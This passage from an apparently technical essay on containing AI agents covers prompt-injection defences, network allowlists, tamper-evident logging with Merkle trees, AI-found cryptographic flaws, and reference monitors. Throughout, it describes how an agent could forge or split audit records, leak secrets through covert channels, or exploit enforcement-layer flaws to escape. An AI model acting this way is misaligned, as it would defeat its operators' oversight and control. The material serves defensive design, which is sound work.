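Suppose a user wants to email Bob about a meeting. The planner's program fetches the messages in a shared channel, uses the reader to find Bob's address in them, and sends the email to that address. An instruction hidden in the messages can't add a step, because the planner never receives the messages. But the instruction could make the reader return an attacker's address. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and checks these labels against a policy before every tool call. The policy might block sending anything to an address that came from an untrusted message.

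*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all planted instructions on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for agents with tools, while completing a comparable share of the tasks. Others have since built on the idea. In *SPA* (2026), the interpreter cannot add, remove or reorder steps once the plan has passed its checks. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before anything runs. Their software maps every path the plan could take and searches for one that breaks a rule such as "never disconnect a computer without approval". If it finds one, it sends the path back to the planner as feedback. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

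With complete separation, the maintenance agent's planner would have to fix a bug without reading the bug report. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let the reader pass information to the planner only as numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. For a bug report, the reader supplies the type of bug, the number of the suspect file and the first and last lines to examine. The researchers argue that values like these cannot contain a command, although a long enough number can encode any text. They limit the length of lists to prevent similar encoding. A stranger can still mislead the agent by making the reader supply the wrong file number.

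Dongol offers a precise test for designs that fix a plan first. It compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. Let *L*(agent) be the set of pairs of secrets that an outsider could tell apart by choosing what the agent reads and watching what it sends. In simplified form, the agent passes if

*L*(agent) ⊆ *L*(reference).

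In other words, hidden instructions must not let the outsider learn anything about the secrets that the normal task would not have revealed. Suppose an assistant's job is to send its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. It passes even if someone tricks it into sending the calendar, because an honest request would have revealed the same information. It fails if someone could also trick it into sending a password reset code.

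Dongol points out that the test measures which secrets an outsider can tell apart, but not how quickly. Suppose an agent's normal task is to tell an outsider whether a single guess at a secret is right or wrong. Some guess would distinguish any two secrets, so an agent tricked into sending the whole secret still passes, even though it reveals much more than the one bit in a normal reply. The analysis also excludes agents that choose each action as they go, as many coding agents do.

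All these designs depend on a trustworthy planner. They protect an obedient agent from outsiders, but if the planning model works against its operator, the plan itself may be the attack. The policy still applies to each tool call, and Nikolaou and colleagues note that it can block some unsafe actions even when the plan is corrupt. A person or a program can also inspect the complete plan before any action takes place. For a model that nobody trusts, being able to inspect the plan is probably more useful than shielding the planner from outsiders.

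### Valid requests that do harm

A request can pass every check and still do damage. The maintenance agent could propose a change that subtly weakens the login system, in a request that uses a listed operation, names the right project and stays within the length limit. Podala Narasimha accepts that a policy can forbid values known to be harmful but can't be used to judge whether a permitted action is wise. An agent might restart a program at the wrong moment, or write a misleading summary for the engineer deciding what to do.

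Harm can also come from a combination of harmless steps. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that may only search for files and move them. A hidden instruction could still make it find private files and put them on a public drive. In the screen-operating agents that Foerster and colleagues tested, the planner wrote out in advance what to do in many possible situations. Outsiders couldn't add an action to the plan, but they could deceive the component that read the screen about which situation the agent was in, and so steer the agent onto a harmful path already in the plan.

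A permitted operation may be more powerful than its name suggests. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe a coding assistant that was limited to approved commands. IBM's testers were still able to run programs of their own choosing on the system behind it, and they reached internal storage that held copies of other projects. The assistant's developers had drawn up the list mostly from commands it used in benchmark tests, leaving out those they considered dangerous, but some of the approved commands could do much more than the developers intended. A list of 20 such commands allows far more than 20 actions, because each command accepts text that can express a huge number of them.

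An agent's creativity matters less when it has few actions to choose from, because it cannot invent a new one. This is relevant to the objection that agents are too creative for rules written with people in mind. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer-service chatbot that can only fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the password or payment settings. The worst the model can do with this interface is choose the wrong one of these three actions.

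Limiting an agent to a few actions is not enough to contain it if the effects of those actions build on one another. Chess has only 20 opening moves, yet a strong player reliably beats a weak one because the game gives them time to combine moves. As the table shows, 8,000 possible requests become 512 billion possible sequences after three requests, so testing every request separately leaves the sequences untested. Separate tests are enough for the chatbot, because fetching an order link a hundred times changes nothing. But changes to a program accumulate, and each may look harmless to a reviewer who sees it alone. A creative agent can therefore do more in software maintenance than the number of its permitted operations suggests.

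### The loss of usefulness

A monitor that refuses every request passes Dongol's security test automatically, so security results are not very informative unless someone also measures how much work the agent still completes.

Jacob and colleagues measured both for three agents. The shopping agent completed about 22% of its tasks and the calendar agent about 90%, with or without their restrictions. Planted instructions had succeeded against these two agents 32% and 63% of the time, and the restrictions reduced both rates to zero. For the bug-fixing agent, the restrictions reduced the success rate of attacks from 98.9% to zero, but they also reduced the share of 180 real bugs it fixed from 68.3% to 45.0%, a loss of about a third. This is probably because bug reports explain the problem in ordinary language, and the typed fields discard most of the explanation.

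Agents that operate a screen may lose more performance. Foerster and colleagues report that these agents kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance, but this figure is generous because it allows five attempts at each task. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without restrictions, the restricted version completed 62 within five attempts and only 31 on the first attempt. The planner couldn't look at the screen, so it had to prepare for every situation in advance. Its plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for the simpler AgentDojo tasks. Performance depended mainly on the quality of the planner, so models newer than the 2025 ones tested may lose less.

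A plan made in advance can't account for facts that emerge only during the work, such as an unexpected test error that makes a programmer change approach. *Twin Agent* (2026) argues that this makes plan-first designs less suitable for long tasks such as software engineering, unless they allow replanning or some restricted feedback. The safest design for a coding agent that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider shows the agent only a strictly formatted summary of other people's code, in which names might be limited to 30 characters. The agent would therefore never see the explanations and examples that programmers normally rely on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building agents for specific jobs instead.

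These results support narrow interfaces for routine work with a predictable form, such as booking meetings. The choice is less clear for software maintenance. If the agent could otherwise damage something important, a company might accept losing a third of its automatic fixes and have people handle the remaining bugs. That loss would be much harder to accept for a business that expected agents to replace most of its programmers.

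### Allowlists and the connections behind them

Network scoping usually relies on an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations, and blocks connections to anything else. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to list what is permitted. In Podala Narasimha's design, an agent can reach only the service that looks up network addresses, the gateway that checks its requests, and the service that runs the model. The separate machines that run code written by the agent normally have no outside connection. The allowlist identifies outside services by name because their numerical addresses change. The network rules built into Amazon's Kubernetes service can't filter by name, so operators there have to add other software.

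An allowlist restricts where an agent can send data but not which data it sends. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email. A hidden instruction could make it send sensitive data in a plausible message, and the network filter would let the message through. CaMeL's labels can help because a policy can use them to block data from a confidential source. Data also leaves through the model service, which must receive whatever the agent reads in order to process it.

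An allowlist also shows only an agent's direct connections. The services on it have their own connections, which anyone who takes over a service can use. The systems an agent could reach this way are its transitive reach. Suppose the maintenance agent can contact the company's code host, a library of software components and the model service. The library downloads new components from the internet, so an agent that took over the library could also contact the internet, even though its allowlist includes no outside websites. NVIDIA's claim about network scoping includes a qualification that covers this kind of additional exploit.

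A simple calculation shows how the risk grows with the number of services. Assume that all three services have outward connections, and that each has an independent 5% chance of compromise over a year. The chance that all three stay secure is 0.95³ ≈ 0.857, so the chance that at least one is compromised is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%.

With ten such services, the total risk would be about 40%. To keep the total for three services to 5%, each could have a risk of no more than 1.7%.

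The 5% figure is illustrative, and it is often unrealistic to assume that the services fail independently. If all three run the same software, one flaw could expose them all. If each service's risk stays at 5%, sharing software makes it less likely that at least one fails, but much more likely that they fail together. The risk also depends on the attacker. A service that withstands ordinary criminals for a year might not withstand an agent that is good at finding flaws and can examine it continuously from inside the company's network. An agent can also choose the weakest of the three, so a strong code host does not make up for a weak library.

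The company can reduce transitive reach by restricting the services as well as the agent. Podala Narasimha describes a case in which an attacker takes over a server that provides tools to the agent but can't send data to an arbitrary outside address, because the server has its own allowlist. Suppose, again for illustration, that an attacker who controls one of the three services has a one-in-five chance of getting past that service's network limits. The risk from each service then falls from 5% to 1%, and the total from 14.3% to about 3%. The company may not be able to restrict services that another firm runs.

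### Removing a connection or filtering it

Removing a connection blocks everything that would pass through it, while a filter relies on software to decide correctly what to let through. The filter has to read data that the agent may have written to deceive or damage it, so a flaw in the filter becomes another way out. Filters also need maintenance because people add an allowed address for an urgent job and forget to remove it, whereas restoring a removed connection usually takes a deliberate decision.

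Removing one of the three connections would reduce the chance of at least one compromise from 14.3% to 9.75%. The best one to remove is the connection to the component library. Each night, a separate program could copy approved components onto storage that the agent can read but not change, so the agent would no longer need a live connection. The agent would have to wait a day for any component that nobody had approved in advance, which would matter little for routine maintenance but more during an emergency repair. The copies could still contain malicious code, so someone would have to check what the program brings in.

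The connection to the model service is harder to remove. A company can remove it by running the model on its own machines inside the same isolated network, but only if it can obtain a model and has hardware powerful enough to run it. Otherwise the company has to keep the connection, and can only restrict it to that one service and keep confidential data out of what the agent reads.

The agent also needs some way to deliver its fixes. The company could remove the agent's connection to the code host and have an executor collect each finished proposal, much as GitHub's service does after the agent stops. The agent could then no longer explore the code host, follow its links or probe it for weaknesses. But the executor has to read the proposal and has its own connection, so the agent keeps some transitive reach. The protection then depends on how little the executor accepts and on whether the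 software that reads each proposal has a flaw the agent could exploit.

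## Keeping a record the agent cannot rewrite

Some harmful requests will pass every check, so a company also needs a reliable record of what its agents did. If the login system has a weakness, investigators will want to know which agent introduced it and what else that agent changed. An agent with something to hide would have a reason to alter the record before investigators read it. Human intruders usually forge log files, as Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz (2021) observe in *SealFS*. An append-only ledger makes such forgery detectable.

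### From a log file to a ledger

Suppose a recorder, a program outside the agent's machine, writes an entry for every request the maintenance agent makes. It then uses the hash function SHA-256 to compute the entry's hash, a 32-byte fingerprint. But a hash stored next to its entry protects very little, because anyone who can change the entry can also replace the hash.

The recorder therefore links each entry to the one before it, as in the *Faramesh* design. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, give the classic formula for this hash chain:

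*C*ₙ = *H*(*C*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *X*ₙ).

Here *X*ₙ is entry number *n*, *H* is the hash function, ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and *C*ₙ summarises the whole log up to entry *n*. Anyone who changes entry 40 has to recompute every summary from *C*₄₀ onwards to hide the change. A computer can do this almost instantly, so the chain only exposes a forger who fails to do it.

Next, the recorder adds a digital signature to the latest summary. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. An agent without the secret key can rewrite the chain but can't sign the result. An agent that has stolen the key can rewrite the chain and sign it, as can a dishonest administrator.

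Finally, the recorder sends each signed summary to people outside the administrators' control, such as an auditor at another firm. A rewritten chain will not match their copies, even if its signature is valid. A signed summary is only about 100 bytes and doesn't reveal the company's code, so the company could give it to almost anyone. Crosby and Wallach suggest that a time-stamping service could print its summaries in a newspaper.

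None of this stops someone from destroying the log. Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to prevent a dishonest operator from deleting records it holds, and aim only to detect the deletion. To recover the lost entries, a company has to keep full copies elsewhere.

### Merkle trees

A hash chain is slow to check. To confirm that an entry belongs to the log, an auditor has to work through every entry between it and the latest signed summary. In a log of one million entries, this takes half a million hashes on average, or 16 MB. A company with a thousand agents would produce a log of this size every day if each agent made a thousand requests.

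A Merkle tree solves this problem by hashing each entry, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. The recorder signs the root instead of the chain's summary. The best-known use is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. Someone with a false certificate for a bank could impersonate the bank's website, so the bank needs to find out if any company has issued one. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling; the specification RFC 9162) uses a tree of seven entries as an example. In the diagram, h4 is the hash of entry 4, and h3–4 is the hash of h3 and h4 joined.

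```
                 root
               /      \
           h1–4        h5–7
          /    \      /    \
      h1–2    h3–4  h5–6    h7
      /  \    /  \  /  \
     h1  h2  h3  h4 h5  h6
```

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. For entry 4, it consists of the three hashes h3, h1–2 and h5–7, so the auditor doesn't need to see the other six entries. The auditor hashes entry 4 to get h4, combines this with h3 to get h3–4, combines that with h1–2 to get h1–4, and combines that with h5–7 to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, the entry is in the log.

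A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains an older one unchanged. Suppose the auditor saved the root, h1–4, when the log had four entries. When the log reaches seven entries, the recorder supplies h5–7, and the auditor checks that combining it with h1–4 gives the new root. If the old log had three entries, the proof needs four hashes. The auditor combines h1–2 and h3 to rebuild the old root, then uses those two hashes with h4 and h5–7 to compute the new one.

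The specification also adds one prefix to entries and a different one to pairs of hashes. Without these prefixes, a forger could present a pair of hashes from inside the tree as an entry.

Each step up the tree roughly halves the number of hashes, so an inclusion proof for a log of *n* entries contains at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. For one million entries, log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9, so the proof contains at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. A consistency proof contains at most one more hash, for a maximum of 672 bytes.

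| Entries in the log | Average proof with a hash chain | Inclusion proof with a Merkle tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 kB | 10 hashes, 320 bytes |
| 1 million | 16 MB | 20 hashes, 640 bytes |
| 1 billion | 16 GB | 30 hashes, 960 bytes |

Crosby and Wallach built a similar tree and tested it on a log of 80 million events. Their proofs were about 3 kB, compared with 800 MB for a hash chain. In 2009, the program added 1,750 events per second on one processor core, while the company with a thousand agents would need about 12 per second. Neither speed nor storage should stop a company from keeping such a ledger.

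### Two versions of the same history

A dishonest recorder could keep two ledgers, each with valid signatures and proofs, and show one to the auditor and the other to everyone else. An AI agent that took over the recorder could do the same. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their specification doesn't prevent this, and that users therefore have to trust each log to some extent.

People who receive signed roots can compare them to catch a recorder that gives them different versions of history. The recorder can't produce a consistency proof that connects two roots from different versions. In Crosby and Wallach's design, anyone who submits an entry immediately forwards the signed root they receive to the auditors, at least one of whom must be honest.

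Auditors can save effort by checking a random sample of roots, but sampling is much better at catching repeated cheating than a single act. If they check one root in ten, a recorder that gives out 50 false roots has a 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5% chance of escaping detection, while one that gives out a single false root has a 90% chance. A saboteur may need to falsify the record only once, so auditors should check every root that covers a sensitive operation.

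### True entries and complete records

A ledger with proofs and independent copies can show that an entry existed when the recorder signed the root and has not changed since, but not that the entry is true. Crosby and Wallach note that a malicious client could insert garbage, which the tree would preserve unchanged. If the maintenance agent reports that it ran all the tests, the ledger proves only that it made this report. It is much better for the recorder to log what it observes directly, such as the test command and the result the test program returned.

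A ledger also can't show that it is complete, since an unrecorded action leaves no gap in the tree. Certificate Transparency deals with this by giving issuers a strong reason to log every certificate. A log that accepts a certificate returns a signed receipt, and browsers are meant to reject any certificate without one.

A company could apply the same rule to its agents. The executor that carries out the maintenance agent's requests would refuse any request without a receipt from the recorder, so an unrecorded request would have no effect. But the rule wouldn't cover actions that bypass the executor, such as running a program inside the agent's own virtual machine or opening a connection by a route nobody knew about.

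*Zero-Trust for Agents* (Bouzoukas, 2025) proposes logging every request, action and outcome, and lists the log's completeness among the measures a company should track. A company can't measure completeness from the log alone, but it can compare the log with a separate count. If the code host shows 1,003 changes by agents and the log shows 1,000, three changes weren't logged. The comparison won't reveal actions missing from both records.

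Even a true and complete ledger is no use if nobody reads it. Laurie and colleagues point out that their logs don't detect false certificates, so website owners have to look for them. Owners can do this easily because they know which certificates they ordered. A company's reviewers have a harder job, because a ledger can record every line of a change to the login system without showing that one line weakens it. Reviewers also have to find the problem in time to act on it.

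### Where the recorder runs and when it writes

If the recorder runs on the agent's machine, an agent that takes control of the machine also controls the recorder. Cryptography can still protect the entries written before the takeover. In Schneier and Kelsey's method, the machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, replaces the key with a hash of itself, and erases the old one. An intruder finds only the current key and can't compute the earlier ones from it. A trusted computer elsewhere holds the first key, so it can recompute the rest and check the old entries.

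Later entries have no such protection, because the intruder now has the key and can make the recorder write anything. An agent could therefore break in first, misbehave afterwards and falsify the record. To prevent this, the recorder has to run where the agent has no access, as it does in GitHub's service. The agent shouldn't have the signing key or permission to change the recorder's settings. It should be able to affect the recorder only through the requests that the recorder logs, although these could still exploit a flaw in the recorder.

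The timing of the entry also matters, because an action that crashes the recorder or cuts its connection may never appear in the record if the recorder writes only after actions finish. If the recorder instead writes the entry and sends the signed root to an outside party before the executor acts, the evidence exists before the action can do any damage.

An entry written before an action shows only that someone requested it, since the executor might fail or an engineer might cancel the request. In Certificate Transparency, an issuer can similarly log a "precertificate" before the real certificate. Laurie and colleagues treat this as a binding statement of intent, so the issuer is accountable for a false precertificate even if the real certificate never follows. For an agent, the recorder could write one entry before the action and another with the outcome. Investigators could then start with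 the requests that have no recorded outcome.

Recording first means that work has to stop whenever the recorder fails. Certificate Transparency avoids most of the waiting by letting a log issue a receipt immediately and add the entry later, within a fixed maximum delay. According to Laurie and colleagues, someone could use a false certificate for up to twice that delay before auditors could see it, or two days if the limit were one day. An agent could do a great deal in that time, so the executor should wait for the entry itself before carrying out sensitive operations, rather than rely on the receipt.

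### Whether the cryptography will hold

Crosby and Wallach assume that an attacker can't forge signatures or find a collision, which is two different inputs with the same hash. Collisions are a particular concern with AI agents because an agent writes much of the text in its own entries. An agent that could find collisions could prepare a harmless change and a harmful one with the same hash, have the recorder log the harmless one, and later swap in the harmful one without altering the root.

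Finding a collision in a sound 256-bit hash function by trial and error takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. At a billion billion attempts per second, this would take about ten trillion years. An inventive agent would instead look for a mathematical weakness that shortened the search. In 2026, AI models found such weaknesses in other cryptographic schemes.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, and had survived two years of expert review. Its security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. This reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version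 from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack but would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength.

The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The one researcher who supervised it mostly managed the project and was not an expert in lattice cryptography. HAWK's developer then withdrew it from the competition, as Samaa TV reported in *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm*. No company had deployed HAWK, so no ledger lost its protection. But the result shows that AI can find a flaw that specialists missed, for much less than many secrets are worth.

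The RSA results of September 2026 needed far less new mathematics. RSA signatures depend on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into its two primes. Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored the 896-bit challenge number RSA-896 with help from Claude and up to 2,048 graphics chips, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026). Weis said this did not affect the 2,048-bit keys in current use.

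Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition had set the previous record of 862 bits earlier that month. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260* (2026) reports that Lu used a known algorithm and that AI agents helped adapt it to graphics chips. The adaptation made the most expensive stage about ten times cheaper, and the whole calculation cost about $414,000.

A 2,048-bit key is much harder to break than the keys in these records. John D. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that an 862-bit key provides 74 bits of security, meaning that breaking it takes about 2⁷⁴ operations. The usual estimate for a 2,048-bit key is 2¹¹², about 275 billion times as much work. Better engineering would have to cut the work by that factor to close the gap, but a new mathematical method could close it sooner.

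Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* describes one such method, which appeared in 2026 and reduces the work of cracking a 2,048-bit key from 2¹¹² to 2⁹⁰ operations. But the attacker first has to get the owner to apply the key billions of times to numbers the attacker has chosen, without the formatting that most RSA systems add. A recorder that formats its signatures properly and signs one root per minute would produce only about 526,000 signatures a year, on values it calculated itself.

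In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for problems related to two newer signature schemes, ML-DSA and FN-DSA. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the algorithm is faster than earlier ones only for structures much larger than those the schemes use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking the smallest version of ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The group still expects others to improve the attack. Anthropic lost some long-term confidence in lattices with this kind of structure, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

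These results also don't affect SHA-256 or the elliptic-curve signatures that many logs use. Anthropic found slightly faster attacks on SHA-1, an older hash function, but ledgers should have stopped using it after researchers published a collision in 2017.

| Component | AI-assisted result in 2026 | Suitable for a ledger now? |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 (hash function) | None of those above | Yes |
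| SHA-1 (hash function) | Attacks improved by less than ten times | No, and it wasn't before |
| RSA signatures, 2,048 bits | Much smaller numbers factored | Yes, until large quantum computers exist |
| Elliptic-curve signatures | None of those above | Yes, until large quantum computers exist |
| ML-DSA and FN-DSA signatures | Quantum attack that is faster only at enormous sizes | Yes |
| HAWK signatures | Key strength roughly halved | No |

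SHA-256 has had much more scrutiny than HAWK, which is a good reason for confidence in it, but the lack of a published attack doesn't prove that none exists. Anthropic points out that within a year its models went from failing at the simplest ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed, and it expects further progress.

A company can also limit how much depends on any one scheme. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends combining schemes that rely on different mathematics and making each one easy to replace. Under Certificate Transparency, a log can't change its hash function or signature scheme during its life, so an operator who wants to change either has to freeze the log, publish a final signed root and start a new log. Another option is a signature scheme such as SLH-DSA, a NIST standard since 2024, whose security depends only on a hash function. Its signatures are at least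 8 kB, which is large for a website but trivial for a recorder that signs once a minute.

A broken signature scheme would do less damage to an old ledger than a broken hash function would. The agent could sign a false history, but that history wouldn't match the roots that outside parties had saved. If the agent could find a second input with the same hash as an existing entry, it could replace that entry and every saved root would still match.

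Attacking SHA-256 directly is probably the hardest way to falsify a ledger. Before the HAWK result, Mythos Preview had found flaws in several major cryptographic libraries, where programmers had implemented the algorithms incorrectly. An agent trying to get into the ledger would have a better chance exploiting errors like these.

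## Unknown flaws in the enforcement layer

Programming errors threaten every structural control, not only the ledger, and a capable agent might find a zero-day in the software that enforces these controls. Computer scientists worked out in the early 1970s what an enforcement layer would need to withstand such an attacker. Most of the software that companies now use to contain agents falls well short of those requirements.

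### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's advice. The panel worried mainly about a malicious user, someone with legitimate access who writes programs to seize control of the machine. It concluded that no commercial system could withstand such a user, because the designers had assumed that any violation would be an accident.

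Critics of structural controls now make much the same complaint, but the panel assumed a strong opponent, a malicious user who could write and run any program. An AI agent that maintains software can do the same, so the panel's requirements apply to AI agents with little change.

The panel proposed a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program may do. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. In the maintenance agent's row, the entry under the login code might be "read", and the entry under the payroll files would be blank.

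Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamper-proof, since an agent that can alter the mechanism can switch it off.
- It must check every access, a requirement that Saltzer and Schroeder later called complete mediation.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The size requirement is the hardest to meet, and the other two depend on it. If nobody can analyse the whole mechanism, nobody can know that it resists tampering or that it checks every access. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same criteria to today's agent software and concludes that rules written in an agent's prompt meet none of them.

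Anderson used the requirements to assess GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each ordinary program to its own area of memory, which is a simple kind of reference monitor. But programs relied on the operating system for tasks such as reading files, and most of the operating system ran with the hardware check suspended, so the hardware didn't check every access. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor didn't help, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to analyse. According to Anderson, similar criticisms applied to every other commercial system, and adding protections afterwards had little chance of making one secure.

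### The confinement problem

A monitor can check every access correctly and still let information out. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program. For example, a company might calculate its taxes with an outside firm's program, which has to read the company's accounts but shouldn't pass them on to the firm. Preventing such leaks is the confinement problem. A company that gives an agent its source code to repair has the same problem, because the agent can't do the work without reading the code.

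Forbidding a program from calling any other program would be enough to confine it. Lampson called this rule "quite impractical" because even ordinary requests to the operating system would break it. A weaker rule lets a confined program call programs that the customer trusts, and requires any untrusted program it calls to be confined as well. For the maintenance agent, this means the company must either trust the library of software components or restrict the library's own connections.

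The weaker rule makes the customer depend on the operating system, because the program has to call it and nothing else confines it. Lampson thought it possible but hard to write a trustworthy operating system, because information can get out in so many ways. A program might leave data in storage that somebody else can read later. It might encode data in a legitimate channel, such as the amount it bills for its services. Or it might use a covert channel, one not intended for communication, such as how heavily it loads a shared computer.

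A maintenance agent has equivalents of all of these: the storage it shares with other programs, the text of its proposed changes, and the timing of its requests. Lampson considered storage fairly easy to deal with once the designers had identified all of it. But he doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system, and a single missed channel is enough for an inventive agent.

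Closing a covert channel can make a system much less efficient, since the operating system may have to slow the program down or create false activity to hide the signal. Limiting how fast the channel can carry information adds less overhead. At one bit per second, an agent could leak a 256-bit encryption key in a little over four minutes. At one bit per hour, it would need almost 11 days, so a company that replaced its keys every week would replace each key before it had fully leaked. The limit is much less useful for a secret that the company can't replace, such as a customer's medical history.

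Anderson and Lampson describe different ways for a boundary to fail. A flaw in a reference monitor is a correctable mistake. A covert channel can exist in software that works as its designers intended, so correcting every programming error would still leave it open.

### How much software has to work

A security guarantee's trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the guarantee that an agent can't affect the physical computer, this set includes the program that runs the virtual machine, the physical computer's kernel and the processor. For the guarantee that the agent can contact only approved addresses, it also includes the firewall and any approved services that can forward traffic. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), unknown flaws in one shared service contributed to the July 2026 incident.

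Programs in an ordinary Linux container send their requests directly to the computer's kernel, so any part of the kernel they can reach is in the trusted computing base. Linux Pro Magazine reported in July 2026 that the kernel had more than 43 million lines of code (*More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2*). No single computer uses all of that code, so the total overstates the problem. More than half of it consists of drivers, which operate particular pieces of hardware (Leemhuis, *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*). But even if only 1% of the kernel mattered for a container, that would still be 430,000 lines, and Anderson considered 300,000 instructions too many.

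A virtual machine gives the programs inside it their own kernel, which its designers treat as untrusted. An agent that takes over this kernel is still inside the virtual machine and needs to exploit a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine to get out.

That software can also be large. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020), in *Firecracker*, give figures for the size of KVM and QEMU, a popular combination. KVM is the part of the Linux kernel that uses the processor's support for virtual machines. QEMU simulates a virtual machine's disks, network cards and other devices. Amazon's engineers wrote Firecracker to replace QEMU for customers who need only a few simple devices. It can't run Windows without significant changes, and it doesn't simulate a screen, a sound card or a USB port.

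| Component | Role | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| GCOS III (1972) | Operating system | 200,000–300,000 instructions |
| Linux kernel 7.2 (2026) | Core of the operating system | 43 million lines |
| QEMU (2020) | Simulated devices | 1.4 million lines |
| KVM (2020) | Use of the processor's virtual machine features | 120,000 lines |
| Firecracker (2020) | A few simulated devices | 50,000 lines |

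Firecracker has 96% fewer lines of code than QEMU, but its trusted computing base also includes KVM and the host's Linux kernel, which allocates memory and processor time. Agache and colleagues chose to rely on these parts of Linux because they had taken decades to get right and Amazon's staff knew how to operate them. They acknowledge that this choice made the trusted computing base larger.

The number of lines of code is only a rough guide to the number of flaws an agent could use. Agache and colleagues cite earlier research that found that only 3% of kernel bugs were in frequently used code, and in their experience a virtual machine uses mostly this code. Containers can also block requests to rarely used parts of the kernel, but then some programs stop working. Virtual machines largely avoid this trade-off, which is a good reason to prefer them for agents that have to run many kinds of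 software.

None of the modern systems in the table meets Anderson's size requirement, since no team can test 50,000 lines in every possible situation, let alone the kernel underneath. Formal verification can replace testing with proof, but only for small programs so far. For everything else, an operator has to assume some flaws remain.

### A simple model of undiscovered flaws

Suppose the enforcement layer contains *n* flaws, any one of which would let an agent out. The agent finds and exploits each flaw with probability *q*, independently of the others. It misses a given flaw with probability 1 − *q*, so the chance that it finds none of them is

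(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| Number of flaws | *q* = 1% | *q* = 10% | *q* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| 5 | 95% | 59% | 3% |
| 20 | 82% | 12% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% | Practically zero |

A boundary with 20 flaws has an 82% chance of holding against an agent that finds each flaw 1% of the time. Against an agent ten times as likely to find each flaw, the same software has only a 12% chance of holding. With a single flaw, the chance against the better agent is still 90%. A company could therefore have years of good experience with a boundary and then lose its protection when it adopts a new model.

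When *q* is small, the formula is close to *e*⁻ⁿ𐞥, so the result depends mainly on *n* multiplied by *q*. If agents become ten times better at finding flaws, the enforcement layer must have only about a tenth as many to stay equally safe. In the example, the number of flaws would have to fall from 20 to 2, which gives 0.9² = 81%.

More attempts have a similar effect to more skill. If a system has 20 flaws and ten agents search it independently, each with a 1% chance of finding any given flaw, the chance that all ten agents find nothing is 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%. That is almost the same as for one agent with a 10% chance of finding each flaw. A company that runs thousands of agents should worry about their combined chance of finding a flaw. In practice, copies of one model would probably try similar ideas, so the tenth search would add less than the first.

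The model also treats all flaws as equally hard to find, which is unrealistic. Suppose an agent is certain to find 2 of the 20 flaws and can't find the other 18. Its average success rate per flaw is 10%, but the boundary is certain to fail. An average from tests can therefore make a boundary look safer than it is. In other ways the model is too pessimistic, because an agent may need to combine several flaws, and someone may notice it searching.

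Nobody knows *n* for a real enforcement layer, because a flaw has to be known before anyone can count it. Changes in *q* are easier to measure.

### How well agents exploit flaws in ordinary software

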